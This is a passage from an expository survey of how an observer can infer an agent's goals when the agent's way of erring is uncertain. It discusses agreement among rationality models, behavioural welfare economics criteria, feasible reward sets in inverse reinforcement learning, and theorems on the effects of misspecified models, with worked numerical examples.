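For goals, the corresponding evidence is a choice in a task where the observer knows what the agent wants. Suppose that, after the two choices of X, the agent chooses between items A and B, each one step away, and the observer knows that it values A at 2 and B at 1. It takes A. The value-reversing agent would have taken B, so that model is refuted, and the probability of GX rises from 0.78 to 0.96. A single choice of Y over X would also have refuted the value-reversing model, but further choices of X never could, because an agent of that kind that wants Y takes X every time. The gain depends on a link like the one between Lehtinen's two climate results: the agent must choose in the same way in both tasks. (With an AI system, knowledge of its training might also reduce e.)

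Lehtinen claims only that agreement increases support for a conclusion, not that it makes the conclusion probable. Critics who point to false assumptions that nobody has varied are right that the conclusion may still be improbable, but this doesn't show that agreement added no support. The same distinction applies to the bound. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the floor whenever e is below 1, but when e = 0.8 the floor rises only from 0.10 to 0.18.

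### Whether a calculation can be evidence

Sceptics deny that agreement between models is evidence, because checking for it takes calculation but no new observation. Dethier argues that this doesn't matter much. Even if a model only encodes what researchers already knew, its output can show them that their earlier data support a hypothesis in a way they hadn't noticed, and learning this should raise their confidence in the hypothesis.

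Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein derived it from general relativity, and Lehtinen cites this as an exceptional case in which one derivation can raise confidence dramatically. In *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009) defend a similar view against the economist Robert Sugden, who argued that robustness analysis only compares models with one another. They regard a model as an aid to reasoning, like pencil and paper in a long sum, and robustness analysis as a check on whether the reasoning is reliable.

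An example with goals shows how a calculation can change an observer's confidence. Suppose an observer has a long record of behavior and two models, with no weight on anything else. A Boltzmann model has a weight of 0.6 and gives the goal G a probability of 0.9. A hyperbolic model has a weight of 0.4, but its implications are so hard to compute that the observer thinks it equally likely to give G a probability of 0.9 or 0.2. For now, the probability of G is

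0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.76.

The observer then runs the computation. If the hyperbolic model also gives 0.9, the probability of G rises to 0.90. If it gives 0.2, the probability drops to 0.62. Agreement raises the probability here because disagreement would have lowered it. The two results average to 0.76, the probability before the computation, so, as with an experiment, the observer could not have expected in advance to become more confident.

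The same test shows when agreement is worthless. In the earlier example with six choices of X and four of Y, the observer could learn nothing by trying more values of β, because every value was bound to favor GX. A logically perfect reasoner would never learn anything from finding that models agree, but would still have to estimate e.

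## A weaker claim: report only what all admissible models share

The Bayesian calculation requires e, the probability that the agent follows none of the listed models, and an observer may have no good way to estimate it. The observer can still work out what each admissible model implies about the agent's goal and assert only what they all imply. This doesn't require the models' agreement to be evidence of anything. People who disagree about how the agent errs can all accept the resulting statement, as long as each person's view is among the listed models.

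In the two-item example, an observer who admits only the optimal agent and the Boltzmann agent with β = 2 can say that taking X favors GX by at least 3.6 to 1. Adding a very noisy Boltzmann agent, with β = 0.1, lowers that bound to about 1.08 to 1, and adding the one-step agent leaves the observer with nothing to report.

### Choices that never conflict

Economists have developed this position furthest, because they want to judge whether a policy makes people better off even when their choices are inconsistent. The traditional method, revealed preference, treats whatever a person chooses as better for them than the alternatives. It gives no clear answer if the person chooses x over y one day and y over x the next.

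Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose keeping only the comparisons on which a person's choices never conflict. They define an ancillary condition as a feature of the situation, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision, that may affect what people choose but has no bearing on how good the options are for them. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on offer and whatever the ancillary conditions.

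Suppose someone can have an apple, a slice of cake or a bag of chips. When they order a day ahead, they take the apple if it is available and otherwise the cake. When they choose on the spot, they take the cake if it is available and otherwise the apple. They never take the chips when either of the others is available, so apple P* chips and cake P* chips. Neither apple P* cake nor cake P* apple holds. Someone choosing for them can therefore rule out the chips but has no guidance on whether to pick the apple or the cake.

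The choices alone can't show whether the order placed a day ahead or the choice on the spot is the better guide, so P* leaves the question open. The earlier order might seem better because the cake wasn't there to tempt anyone, but Bernheim and Rangel answer that others would favor the choice on the spot, since people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. An observer with independent grounds for distrusting some choices may discard them before deriving P*, but Bernheim and Rangel want those grounds stated openly.

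P* never forms a cycle, even if the person's choices do. If a P* b, b P* c and c P* a all held, the person could never choose anything from the set of all three, yet people do choose something. P* also makes more comparisons than any other criterion that never overrules a choice. Ranking x above y when the person once chose y with x available would treat that choice as a mistake, so a criterion that never overrules a choice can rank x above y only where P* does.

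Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by what people choose and do not try to infer the objectives behind those choices, partly because objectives are hard to identify when choices conflict. To turn x P* y into a claim about a goal, an observer must assume that an agent that never chooses y over x wants x at least as much as y. This assumption fails for an agent that always picks the worse option, and may fail for one that only sometimes errs.

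### Preferences compatible with an assumed way of erring

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one underlying ranking and that some mental process distorts it. A distortion function D lists, for each possible true ranking, all the rankings the person might display. Given a set of displayed rankings, the observer keeps every possible true ranking that could have produced all of them. D serves as a rationality model, except that it does not specify how likely each distortion is.

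In their main example, a person chooses from options a, b and c, always presented in alphabetical order. On Mondays the person takes c if available and otherwise a. On Fridays the person takes a if available and otherwise c. P* ranks both a and c above b but does not rank a and c against each other.

Now suppose the person is a satisficer, who goes through the options in order and takes the first one that is good enough, or the best one if none is. On Monday the person passed over a to reach c, so a was not good enough and c must be better. On Friday the person took a because their standards were lower. The person also took a over b on Monday, when neither was good enough, so a is better than b. The only true ranking that fits is c, a, b.

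One conjecture is that this person is a satisficer who can't go back, and so takes the last option seen when none is good enough. It fails because such a satisficer would have taken b from the pair a and b on Mondays, and this person took a. Rubinstein and Salant also consider people whose small errors can swap only neighboring options in their true ranking. They use this conjecture for survey answers about political parties, but it can also be applied to this person's choices.

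| Assumed way of erring | True rankings that fit, best first |
|---|---|
| Takes the first option that is good enough, otherwise the best | c, a, b |
| Takes the first option that is good enough, otherwise the last one seen | None |
| Sometimes swaps neighboring options | c, a, b or a, c, b |

Rubinstein and Salant recommend that an observer with several conjectures reject those that the data refute and keep every ranking that fits at least one of the rest. Here the remaining conjectures share only the conclusion that b is worst. To conclude that c is better than a, the observer has to assume that the agent satisfices.

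The surviving models share exactly what P* gives in this example, but not always. Suppose a person ranks four options twice, first as c, b, a, d and then as d, b, a, c. Both rankings place b above a, so P* does too. Rubinstein and Salant assume that large mistakes come with smaller ones, so anyone who reverses two options also reverses everything between them. Only two true rankings are compatible with this assumption and the observed rankings, c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and both place a above b, contrary to P*. If the true ranking is c, a, b, d, the person swapped a and b the first time and reversed the whole list the second time, and both errors put b ahead of a.

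People may rarely err in this way, but the example shows that agreement among choices differs from agreement among models. Another observed choice can remove a comparison from P* but never add one, so P* tends to become less informative as the record grows. By contrast, with a fixed distortion function, another displayed ranking can only eliminate candidates, so the remaining candidates tend to agree on more.

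### The case for committing to a model of mistakes

Some economists think that declining to choose a model wastes much of what behavior can show. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin first argue that everyone must make some assumptions that choices leave untested. Someone who picks candy over an apple may still be happier when only the apple is available, because the candy creates an unpleasant temptation. Letting them choose in advance whether candy will be available might not reveal this, since giving it up could feel like admitting weakness. So even an economist who assumes perfect rationality must also assume something about how the available options, apart from the one chosen, affect well-being.

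Their positive argument is that a person's mistakes can reveal what the person wants. Suppose a coin has just come up heads three times, and a woman chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. With no earlier flips, she chooses the other bet. If past flips don't change what money is worth to her, she must believe that tails is now due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

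After another three heads, she chooses between two bets that pay in fruit. The first pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails, and the second pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She takes the first. Since she expects tails, she thinks she is choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she likes oranges more and would choose them if no coin were involved.

An observer who relies on P* could not reach this conclusion. If the earlier flips count as an ancillary condition, her choices between the fruit bets conflict, because she takes the bets with 5 pieces when she has no flips to look at. If the observer discards the choices she made after three heads as mistaken, the rest show only that she likes more fruit. The observer could learn more from the discarded choices, but only with a model of her mistake.

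This method needs a setting where the person's preferences are obvious, such as the bets for money, so the observer can work out the error there and correct for it elsewhere. It assumes that the same error operates in both settings. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a fully rational model could reproduce all the woman's choices, for instance by giving her a taste for betting on tails after heads. They prefer the gambler's fallacy because it makes general predictions in advance, while someone would have to invent each odd taste after seeing the choice. That is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it relies on psychology and not on the choices alone.

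Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014), also argue that a policy maker who observes inconsistent choices should use a model of how people choose rather than an approach without one, though they discuss the difficulties of using a model. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, borrows their phrase for what the policy maker needs, a reliable "way to disrespect choice." By contrast, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), criticize the idea that a rational agent with coherent preferences lies beneath people's errors. If they are right, removing the errors may not uncover a single goal.

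In goal inference, the arguments for choosing a model of the agent's mistakes are strong when the observer has good evidence about those mistakes, but they don't justify choosing one without it. An observer who lacks that evidence can still run several models of error, as Rubinstein and Salant do, and report only the conclusions shared by every model that hasn't been ruled out.

### Feasible reward sets

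In IRL, the corresponding method returns a feasible reward set, which contains every reward function compatible with the data and the observer's assumptions. The simplest version assumes an optimal agent and keeps every reward under which the observed behavior is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to several imperfect demonstrators who share a true reward.

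They assume that someone has declared, for each demonstrator k, a limit εₖ on how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. A reward function r stays in the set if, for every demonstrator,

(best achievable return under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ εₖ.

Return here means average reward, with later rewards discounted. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all combinations of state and action. Without such a rule, anyone could satisfy the limits by shrinking every reward.

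Kim and colleagues call this approach model-free because it doesn't specify how likely each mistake is. It still assumes that the agent is rational enough to keep the loss from its mistakes within the limit. Its advantage over a list of models is that a single limit covers noise, short-sightedness, fatigue and any other pattern of error that causes a small enough loss, including patterns nobody has thought of.

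Suppose there are three items, X, Y and Z, with no delays and values that add up to 1. Demonstrator A always takes X, demonstrator B always takes Y, and we know that each takes an item worth at most 0.1 less than the best one. A's choices then imply that Y and Z are each worth at most 0.1 more than X, and B's choices imply that X and Z are each worth at most 0.1 more than Y.

| Item | Possible values given A's choices | Possible values given both |
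|---|---|---|
| X | 0.27 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Y | 0 to 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Z | 0 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.40 |

The observer can now assert that X and Y are each worth at least 0.27 and that Z is worth at most 0.40. Any of the three could still be the best item.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks the set if the newcomer's limit is below the share of the newcomer's behavior that no earlier demonstrator showed, divided by the number of state-action pairs already seen. All of B's choices are new and A's record contains one pair, so any limit below 1 would have been low enough.

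Their other main results concern the truly optimal policy, which no demonstrator needs to follow. They measure the most this policy can fall short of optimal under any reward left in the set. If this gap is zero, the policy is optimal under every remaining reward, even if those rewards represent different goals.

One theorem bounds the gap in terms of how closely some mixture of the demonstrators resembles the optimal policy. If the frequencies with which the mixture visits each state and takes each action differ from the optimal ones by a total of 0.1, and its average limit is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15.

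Another theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but together the demonstrators must make enough different kinds of mistake. Suppose a demonstrator's limit is 0.10, and under the correct reward it falls 0.06 short of the optimal policy. Under some wrong reward, that same policy falls more than 0.05 short of the best. If the demonstrator trails the policy by more than 0.06 under the wrong reward, it falls more than 0.11 short of the best. This exceeds its limit, so the wrong reward is ruled out. If every such reward is ruled out this way by at least one demonstrator, the gap is at most 0.05.

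Kim and colleagues also tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short under the reward each method recovered. With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for a maximum entropy method, which assumes noisy optimality. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfalls were 0.043 and 0.550. The maximum entropy method hardly improved because it fits a reward to the pooled behavior, all of which was poor.

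In a second test, they trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model trained with their method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would achieve.

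In the grid, Kim and colleagues selected the reward from the set that most favored the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. They trained the language model on a similar objective. The tests therefore support the limits combined with a rule for choosing among rewards, and that rule is a further assumption. These figures don't measure what every reward in the set shares.

### When the shared part is thin, and when it is wrong

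Kim and colleagues needed a selection rule because a constant reward fits any behavior, so it satisfies every limit and is always in the set. An agent with a constant reward doesn't prefer anything to anything else, so no preference is common to all the rewards in the set. An observer who reports only what those rewards share therefore can't predict any of the agent's choices.

How much the admissible models share in practice depends on the data. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied two model-free criteria to standard data sets from the laboratory and the field. Although people's choices were inconsistent, the criteria usually left little doubt about which option to select from each set. An earlier version of the paper reports that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand but allows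 tight predictions for most observed ones. Real people are apparently much more consistent than they might have been. But these results concern conflicts between choices. Even if a person's choices were perfectly consistent, so that P* ranked many of the options, the admissible rationality models could still disagree about what that person wants.

The shared part can also be wrong if every admissible model contains the same false assumption, such as that the agent knows what is in each package. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the true rewards. Suppose that in the three-item example the true values are 0.3 for X, 0.1 for Y and 0.6 for Z, but both demonstrators believe that Z is worthless. A then loses 0.3 by taking X, and B loses 0.5 by taking Y. With both limits set at 0.1, the observer will wrongly assert that Z is worth at most 0.40.

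The calculation would not reveal the error. Rubinstein and Salant's observer can reject the conjecture if no true ranking fits the data, as happened with the satisficer who can't go back. But a feasible reward set of this kind always contains the constant reward, so it is never empty and the observer can't detect a bad limit this way.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that limits may be unavailable in practice and suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs. Loose limits are safer but less informative. If the observer raises both limits to 0.5, the set again includes the true values, but X and Y could be worth nothing and Z could be worth anything from 0 to 0.67. The coverage theorem also becomes harder to apply, because it needs demonstrators whose real shortfalls are close to their declared limits.

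## Whether a wrong rationality model can still return the right goal

A false rationality model can still lead to the right goal. If most false models do, an observer who infers the same goal from several of them is probably right. But if small errors in a model usually lead to the wrong goal, several models can agree on a wrong one. In the Bayesian calculation, a model was good if it was close enough to the agent, but how close was not specified.

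In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) determine whether each of the three rationality models in common use can still return the right goal when the model is wrong. They assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, so too little data can't be the cause of a wrong inference.

### What it means to tolerate an error

Let f be the rationality model that the observer assumes, and let g be the way the agent really chooses. An agent with the true reward R* follows the policy g(R*), and the observer returns some reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under the assumed model:

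f(R_H) = g(R*)

Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R1) = g(R2), then R1 and R2 count as the same goal. Whatever the observer returns is then equivalent to the truth.
2. The assumed model f can produce every policy that g can produce. Otherwise the observer might see behavior that f makes impossible, and the result would depend on how the particular algorithm handles such data.
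3. If f(R1) = f(R2), then R1 and R2 count as the same goal. In other words, the observer would get the goal right if f were true.
4. f and g are different. If they were the same, there would be no error to tolerate.

Suppose the observer assumes a Boltzmann agent with β = 2, but the real agent takes whichever item it prefers 90% of the time, however slight the preference. Items X and Y are equally near, and the agent takes X 90% of the time, so the observer infers that X is worth ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.1 more than Y. The observer is right that X is worth more, but the size of the gap comes from the wrong model. Whether the observer has inferred the right goal depends on what "the same goal" means in the first condition.

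### Two standards of sameness

Skalse and Abate use two standards. Under the first, two reward functions are the same if they have the same optimal policies in the given environment. Under the second, they must put all policies in the same order, from best to worst. If J1(π) and J2(π) are the total discounted rewards to expect from policy π under R1 and R2, the second standard requires that

J1(π) > J1(π′) exactly when J2(π) > J2(π′)

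for every pair of policies. Any two reward functions that meet the second standard also meet the first.

Suppose items X, Y and Z are worth 3, 2 and 0 under one reward function and 3, 1 and 0 under another. Always taking X is the best policy under both, so they meet the first standard. But tossing a coin between X and Z earns 1.5 on average under both, while always taking Y earns 2 under one and 1 under the other. The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite order, so they fail the second standard. The first standard is enough for someone who can carry out the best policy, but someone who has to choose among worse policies needs the second.

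Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions order all policies alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first change multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds and subtracts rewards that cancel after discounting. The third, redistribution, moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 on heads and 0 on tails could give 5 either way.

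A lemma makes the definition easy to apply. If f meets the third condition, it is robust to g exactly when g differs from f and, for every reward function, the real agent behaves as an f-agent would with some equivalent reward function. One can therefore find every error that f tolerates by listing the changes to the reward function that leave the goal the same and working out how each would alter an f-agent's behavior.

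### What the three standard models tolerate

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ordering right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, provided that every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

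The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. An optimal agent's behavior shows which actions are best in each state. (Skalse and Abate ignore how often it takes each of several equally good actions.) Two reward functions therefore lead to the same optimal behavior exactly when they have the same optimal policies. Suppose that an agent of some other kind, with reward R1, behaves as an optimal agent with reward R2 would. The first condition requires R1 and R2 to have the same optimal policies, so an optimal agent with reward R1 would behave this way too. The same reasoning applies to every reward function, so the other agent always behaves as an optimal agent would, which contradicts the assumption that it is a different kind of agent.

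An observer who assumes optimality and sees an agent take X 90% of the time and Y 10% must conclude that the agent values them equally. Under the second standard, the optimality assumption fails even when it is true. An optimal agent always takes X, whether the three items are worth 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 1 and 0, and an observer can't infer the full ordering from that choice.

The Boltzmann model does much better under the first standard. It tolerates every g that gives each action some chance and satisfies

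argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q(s, a)

in every state s. In words, the actions that the agent takes most often are the ones with the highest expected discounted reward. Suppose an agent takes the best of three items 50% of the time, the second best 20% and the worst 30%. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann agent will get the second and third items the wrong way round but will correctly identify the best one. Skalse and Abate expect that the requirement about every action having some chance could usually be dropped, because a sensible algorithm would treat an action that the agent never takes as merely rare.

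This condition resembles the core assumption that an agent usually picks what serves its goal better. Earlier, that assumption led to the wrong goal for an inattentive agent, whose ten choices suggested X although it wanted Y. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the agent's complete policy rather than only ten choices. If the observer could watch the agent make each of those choices thousands of times, the agent would pick Y more often than X in every case.

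Under the second standard, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β. This follows from the lemma because, of the three changes that preserve the ordering of policies, potential shaping and redistribution don't affect a Boltzmann agent's behavior, and multiplying the rewards has the same effect as changing β. If the agent's β is 4 and the observer assumes 2, the observer infers values of 6, 4 and 0 when the true values are 3, 2 and 0, but the ordering of policies stays the same. The result holds even if the agent's β depends on its reward function.

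Skalse and Abate later explained why other models are likely to have a harmless parameter of this kind. Suppose a model's policy changes continuously with the reward function, but multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the policy unchanged. Shrinking the rewards toward zero then never changes the policy, so by continuity the agent behaves as it would with no rewards, whatever its goal. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to the scale of rewards, and an error that changes only this scale doesn't change the ordering.

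In the maximal causal entropy model, α is the weight the agent puts on randomness. Under the second standard, the model tolerates only a wrong α. Under the first, Skalse and Abate find no intuitive description of what the model tolerates, but they place its robustness somewhere between that of the other two models.

The maximal causal entropy model can also conflict with the Boltzmann model. Suppose an agent can go left to a room with one item worth 1, or right to a room with three items worth 0.9 each, and may take only one item. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the freedom to choose at random among three items adds ln(3) ≈ 1.1 to the right room's value. A maximal causal entropy agent therefore goes right 71% of the time, although the best item is on the left. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann agent would infer that the best item is on the right.

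### Small errors in the discount rate

Errors in the discount rate are much more dangerous than errors in β. Suppose an agent can take item X, worth 2, on the first step, or enter a side room and take item Y, worth 1, on the second. Rewards on the first step count in full, and γ multiplies those on the second, so at γ = 0.9 going for X is worth 2 and going for Y is worth 0.9.

Suppose the agent also gets a reward of 900 for entering the room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it with Y. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. They also cancel if entering carries a penalty of 900 and leaving with Y earns a reward of 1,000. At γ = 0.89, neither pair cancels.

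| Reward function | Value of going for Y at γ = 0.90 | Value of going for Y at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra payments | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Paid to enter, charged to leave | 0.90 | 10.89 |
| Charged to enter, paid to leave | 0.90 | −9.11 |

Suppose the agent is optimal, discounts at 0.89 and has no extra rewards in its reward function, so it takes X. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.9, an error of only 0.01, finds that all three reward functions fit and may return the second. At the agent's real rate, that reward function makes Y worth more than five times as much as X, so anyone who used it to help the agent would fetch the wrong item.

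The general theorem covers any model that is invariant to potential shaping, which means that shaping the rewards at the assumed discount rate leaves the policy unchanged. All three standard models have this property. If such a model assumes one discount rate and the agent uses another, the model isn't robust even under the first standard. The only exception is an environment in which the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next. The proof works like the example. Shaping at rate γ1 with a payment of size K on one state, then judging the result at rate γ2, changes the value of a policy by

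K × n × (γ1 − γ2)

plus a constant, where n is the discounted number of times that the policy enters the state. However close the two rates are, a large enough K makes a different policy optimal.

A matching theorem covers errors about how the environment responds to actions. Suppose an action triggers a coin toss, and the agent gets 1,000 on heads and loses 1,000 on tails. If the coin is fair, the toss is worth nothing on average, so an observer who assumes a fair coin can't tell whether the agent cares about it. But if the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the toss is worth an average of 510 − 490 = 20. Any model unaffected by redistribution fails this way when the observer is even slightly wrong about the probabilities. Such models include all three standard ones and, Skalse and Abate argue, almost any sensible one.

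Both standards are all-or-nothing, so these results don't show how far off the inferred reward function is when the discount rate is slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error as a distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the two order all policies alike. For any error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities, however small, the standard models can't guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 0.5 of the truth. Skalse and Abate had at first presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would lead to only a slightly wrong reward function.

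They also found that no model whose policy varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a nearly right answer when the observed policy is slightly off. For example, the inference can fail when choices are nearly even. If X is worth 0.01 more than Y, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes X 50.25% of the time, and if Y is worth 0.01 more, it takes X 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. An observer can guard against this by not inferring a preference when choices are close to even. This wouldn't help with the side room, where the optimal agent takes X every time.

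These theorems show that inference isn't guaranteed to return the right goal, not that it usually fails. The misleading reward functions in the side-room example contain payments hundreds of times larger than the value of either item, and few observers would find them plausible. At γ = 0.89, Y looks better than X only if K is above 111, so an observer with good reason to rule out such large payments would get the right answer. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the problem. For instance, if only a single transition has any reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the true reward must lie within the restricted set, which the agent's behavior can't establish.

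### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a more accurate model of human behavior always leads to a more accurate inferred reward. Their observer uses a reward function with parameters θ and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the agent's real policy. This is the average, over the agent's actions, of the log ratio of each action's probability under the real policy to its probability under the model, and it is zero when the two policies match.

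Their first result is discouraging. In one example, an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of

a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ)

so it favors low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when θ is near 1. The observer assumes a Boltzmann agent, sees the agent pick 1, and infers that θ is about 1. But this agent has an odd bias. When its θ is below 0.001, it gives a billion times the normal weight to numbers in a tiny interval around the one that the observer happened to see. If the interval reaches a trillionth below 1, the agent picks from it only about 6 times in 10,000, so its policy is almost the same as the model's. Yet its θ is near 0, and the inference is about as wrong as it can be.

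Hong and colleagues prove that if actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any data set, there is an agent whose policy is as close to the model as one likes in every state and under every reward, but for which the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. They also argue that this is unlikely in practice, because the construction puts the agent's bias exactly where the data fell, so the data consist of actions that the agent hardly ever takes.

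Their second result assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value, and the divergence is an average over the states that the agent visits.

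With unlimited data, the inferred θ fits the behavior at least as well as the true θ. It can't fit better by more than the divergence, because no model fits an agent's behavior better than the agent's own policy. Log-concavity means that moving a distance d from the best fit worsens the fit by at least cd²/2. So if the inferred and true θ are a distance d apart, cd²/2 is at most the divergence, which gives the bound. Because the bound limits the squared error, the error itself may shrink more slowly than the divergence. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows an error of 0.2, and cutting the divergence a hundredfold cuts the allowed error only tenfold.

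Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular mistakes can cause. For a wrong discount rate, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ1 − γ2| / [(1 − γ1)(1 − γ2)]

and there is a similar bound for wrong beliefs about how the environment responds. These bounds can be very loose. With 5 actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500. If θ must lie between 1 and 4, the squared error can never exceed 9 anyway, so the guarantee is empty unless c is above 111.

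Log-concavity can also fail for an ordinary, nearly optimal agent with no contrived bias. In a 3 × 3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up from the center is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

One pair of theorems shows that a tiny error in the discount rate can ruin the inference, while another shows that the damage stays in proportion to the error. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, whereas in the side-room example many reward functions fit equally well and the harm comes from picking the wrong one. Skalse and Abate object that this uniqueness rarely holds in practice, and that log-concavity is an opaque condition. They also criticize measuring error by the plain distance between reward functions. Values of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) for two items are very close but express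 opposite preferences, while (1, 0) and (100, 0) are far apart but express the same preference.

Assuming uniqueness is reasonable when the observer knows nearly everything about the reward and needs only one missing number, but much less reasonable when the observer starts with no idea what the agent wants.

### Tests on simulated and human behavior

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are of the favorable kind, with only one number to infer. The first used three 8 × 4 grids. The goal had a reward of 3, a nearer waypoint had a reward of 1, and lava had a reward of 0. The agent slipped 30% of the time, moving in an unintended direction. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, which it chose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted the future more steeply than the observer's rate of 0.98.

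In all three grids, the error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the divergence between the agent's policy and the model. The same false belief about slipping caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the agent's behavior more there. The divergence was therefore a better predictor of the error than the size of the false belief.

The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. The observer inferred the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 10,000 recorded actions. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had stopped training early. The error in the inferred position again grew more slowly than the divergence.

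In the human test, ten people played a simplified version of the game. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and treated it as the real human policy. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer's model started as a nearly optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in more of the human policy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the human policy, and there was no sign that a slightly wrong model led to a very wrong answer.

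This is good evidence that a nearly right model is safe in problems of this kind, but weaker evidence about whether rival models agree. Every model in the human test lay on a straight line from the first model toward the real human policy, so all but the first contained some of that policy. An observer with several false models has no such line to follow and doesn't know which model is closest to the agent.

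### Which agreements could have failed

In the earlier example with six choices of X and four of Y, every value of β had to favor X, so trying more values added no information. The theorem about β extends this to complete policies in any environment by showing that Boltzmann models differing only in β always return the same ordering of policies.

The same is true of the much larger class of models to which the Boltzmann model is robust under the first standard. In every model in that class, the most frequent action is the best one, so all those that can account for a given policy imply the same optimal policies. They are all right if the agent does take its best action most often, and all wrong if it doesn't. A second model from the class therefore adds no information, however different its equations look.

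The guarantee for β covers only the choices the observer has watched, and it may fail for new ones if the observer already knows the value of one item. Suppose Y is worth 1, and a Boltzmann agent prefers a 50% chance of X to a certain Y by log-odds of 0.5. With β = 1, the observer infers that X is worth 3, and with β = 4, that it is worth 2.25. The two models then give different answers about whether a 40% chance of X is better than a certain Y, because the first values that chance at 1.2 and the second at 0.9. If they had given the same answer, the observer could have used it without knowing which of the two β values was right.

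Agreement across discount rates is more informative because it depends on what the agent does. Suppose an optimal agent chooses between X, one step away, and Y, three steps away. If it takes X, we can't tell which item is worth more at any discount rate below 1, because the agent may only be avoiding the longer wait. If it takes Y, then Y must be worth more at every such rate, because the agent was willing to wait longer for it. Estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, so this agreement removes a real source of doubt.

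Even this kind of agreement can come from the inference algorithm rather than the agent's behavior. In the side-room example, an algorithm that favors small rewards would return something close to the true values at γ = 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91. The three results would agree because the algorithm excludes payments of 900 and 1,000, even though the behavior doesn't rule them out. To test the verdict, an observer would have to search for reward functions that fit the behavior at one value of γ and reverse the verdict at another, then give a reason for rejecting each one.

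## What experiments show when the rationality model is wrong

To find out how often a false rationality model misleads an observer, a researcher has to know the agent's real goal and compare the inferred goal with it. A theorem about the worst case can't provide that frequency. The comparison is hard to make with people, Chan and colleagues explain, because an experimenter who asks people what they want, or infers it from what they do, has to assume something about how they err. If that assumption were wrong, correct inferences would look like mistakes. Most researchers have therefore simulated agents and chosen the goals and biases themselves.

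### Treating a biased agent as a noisy one

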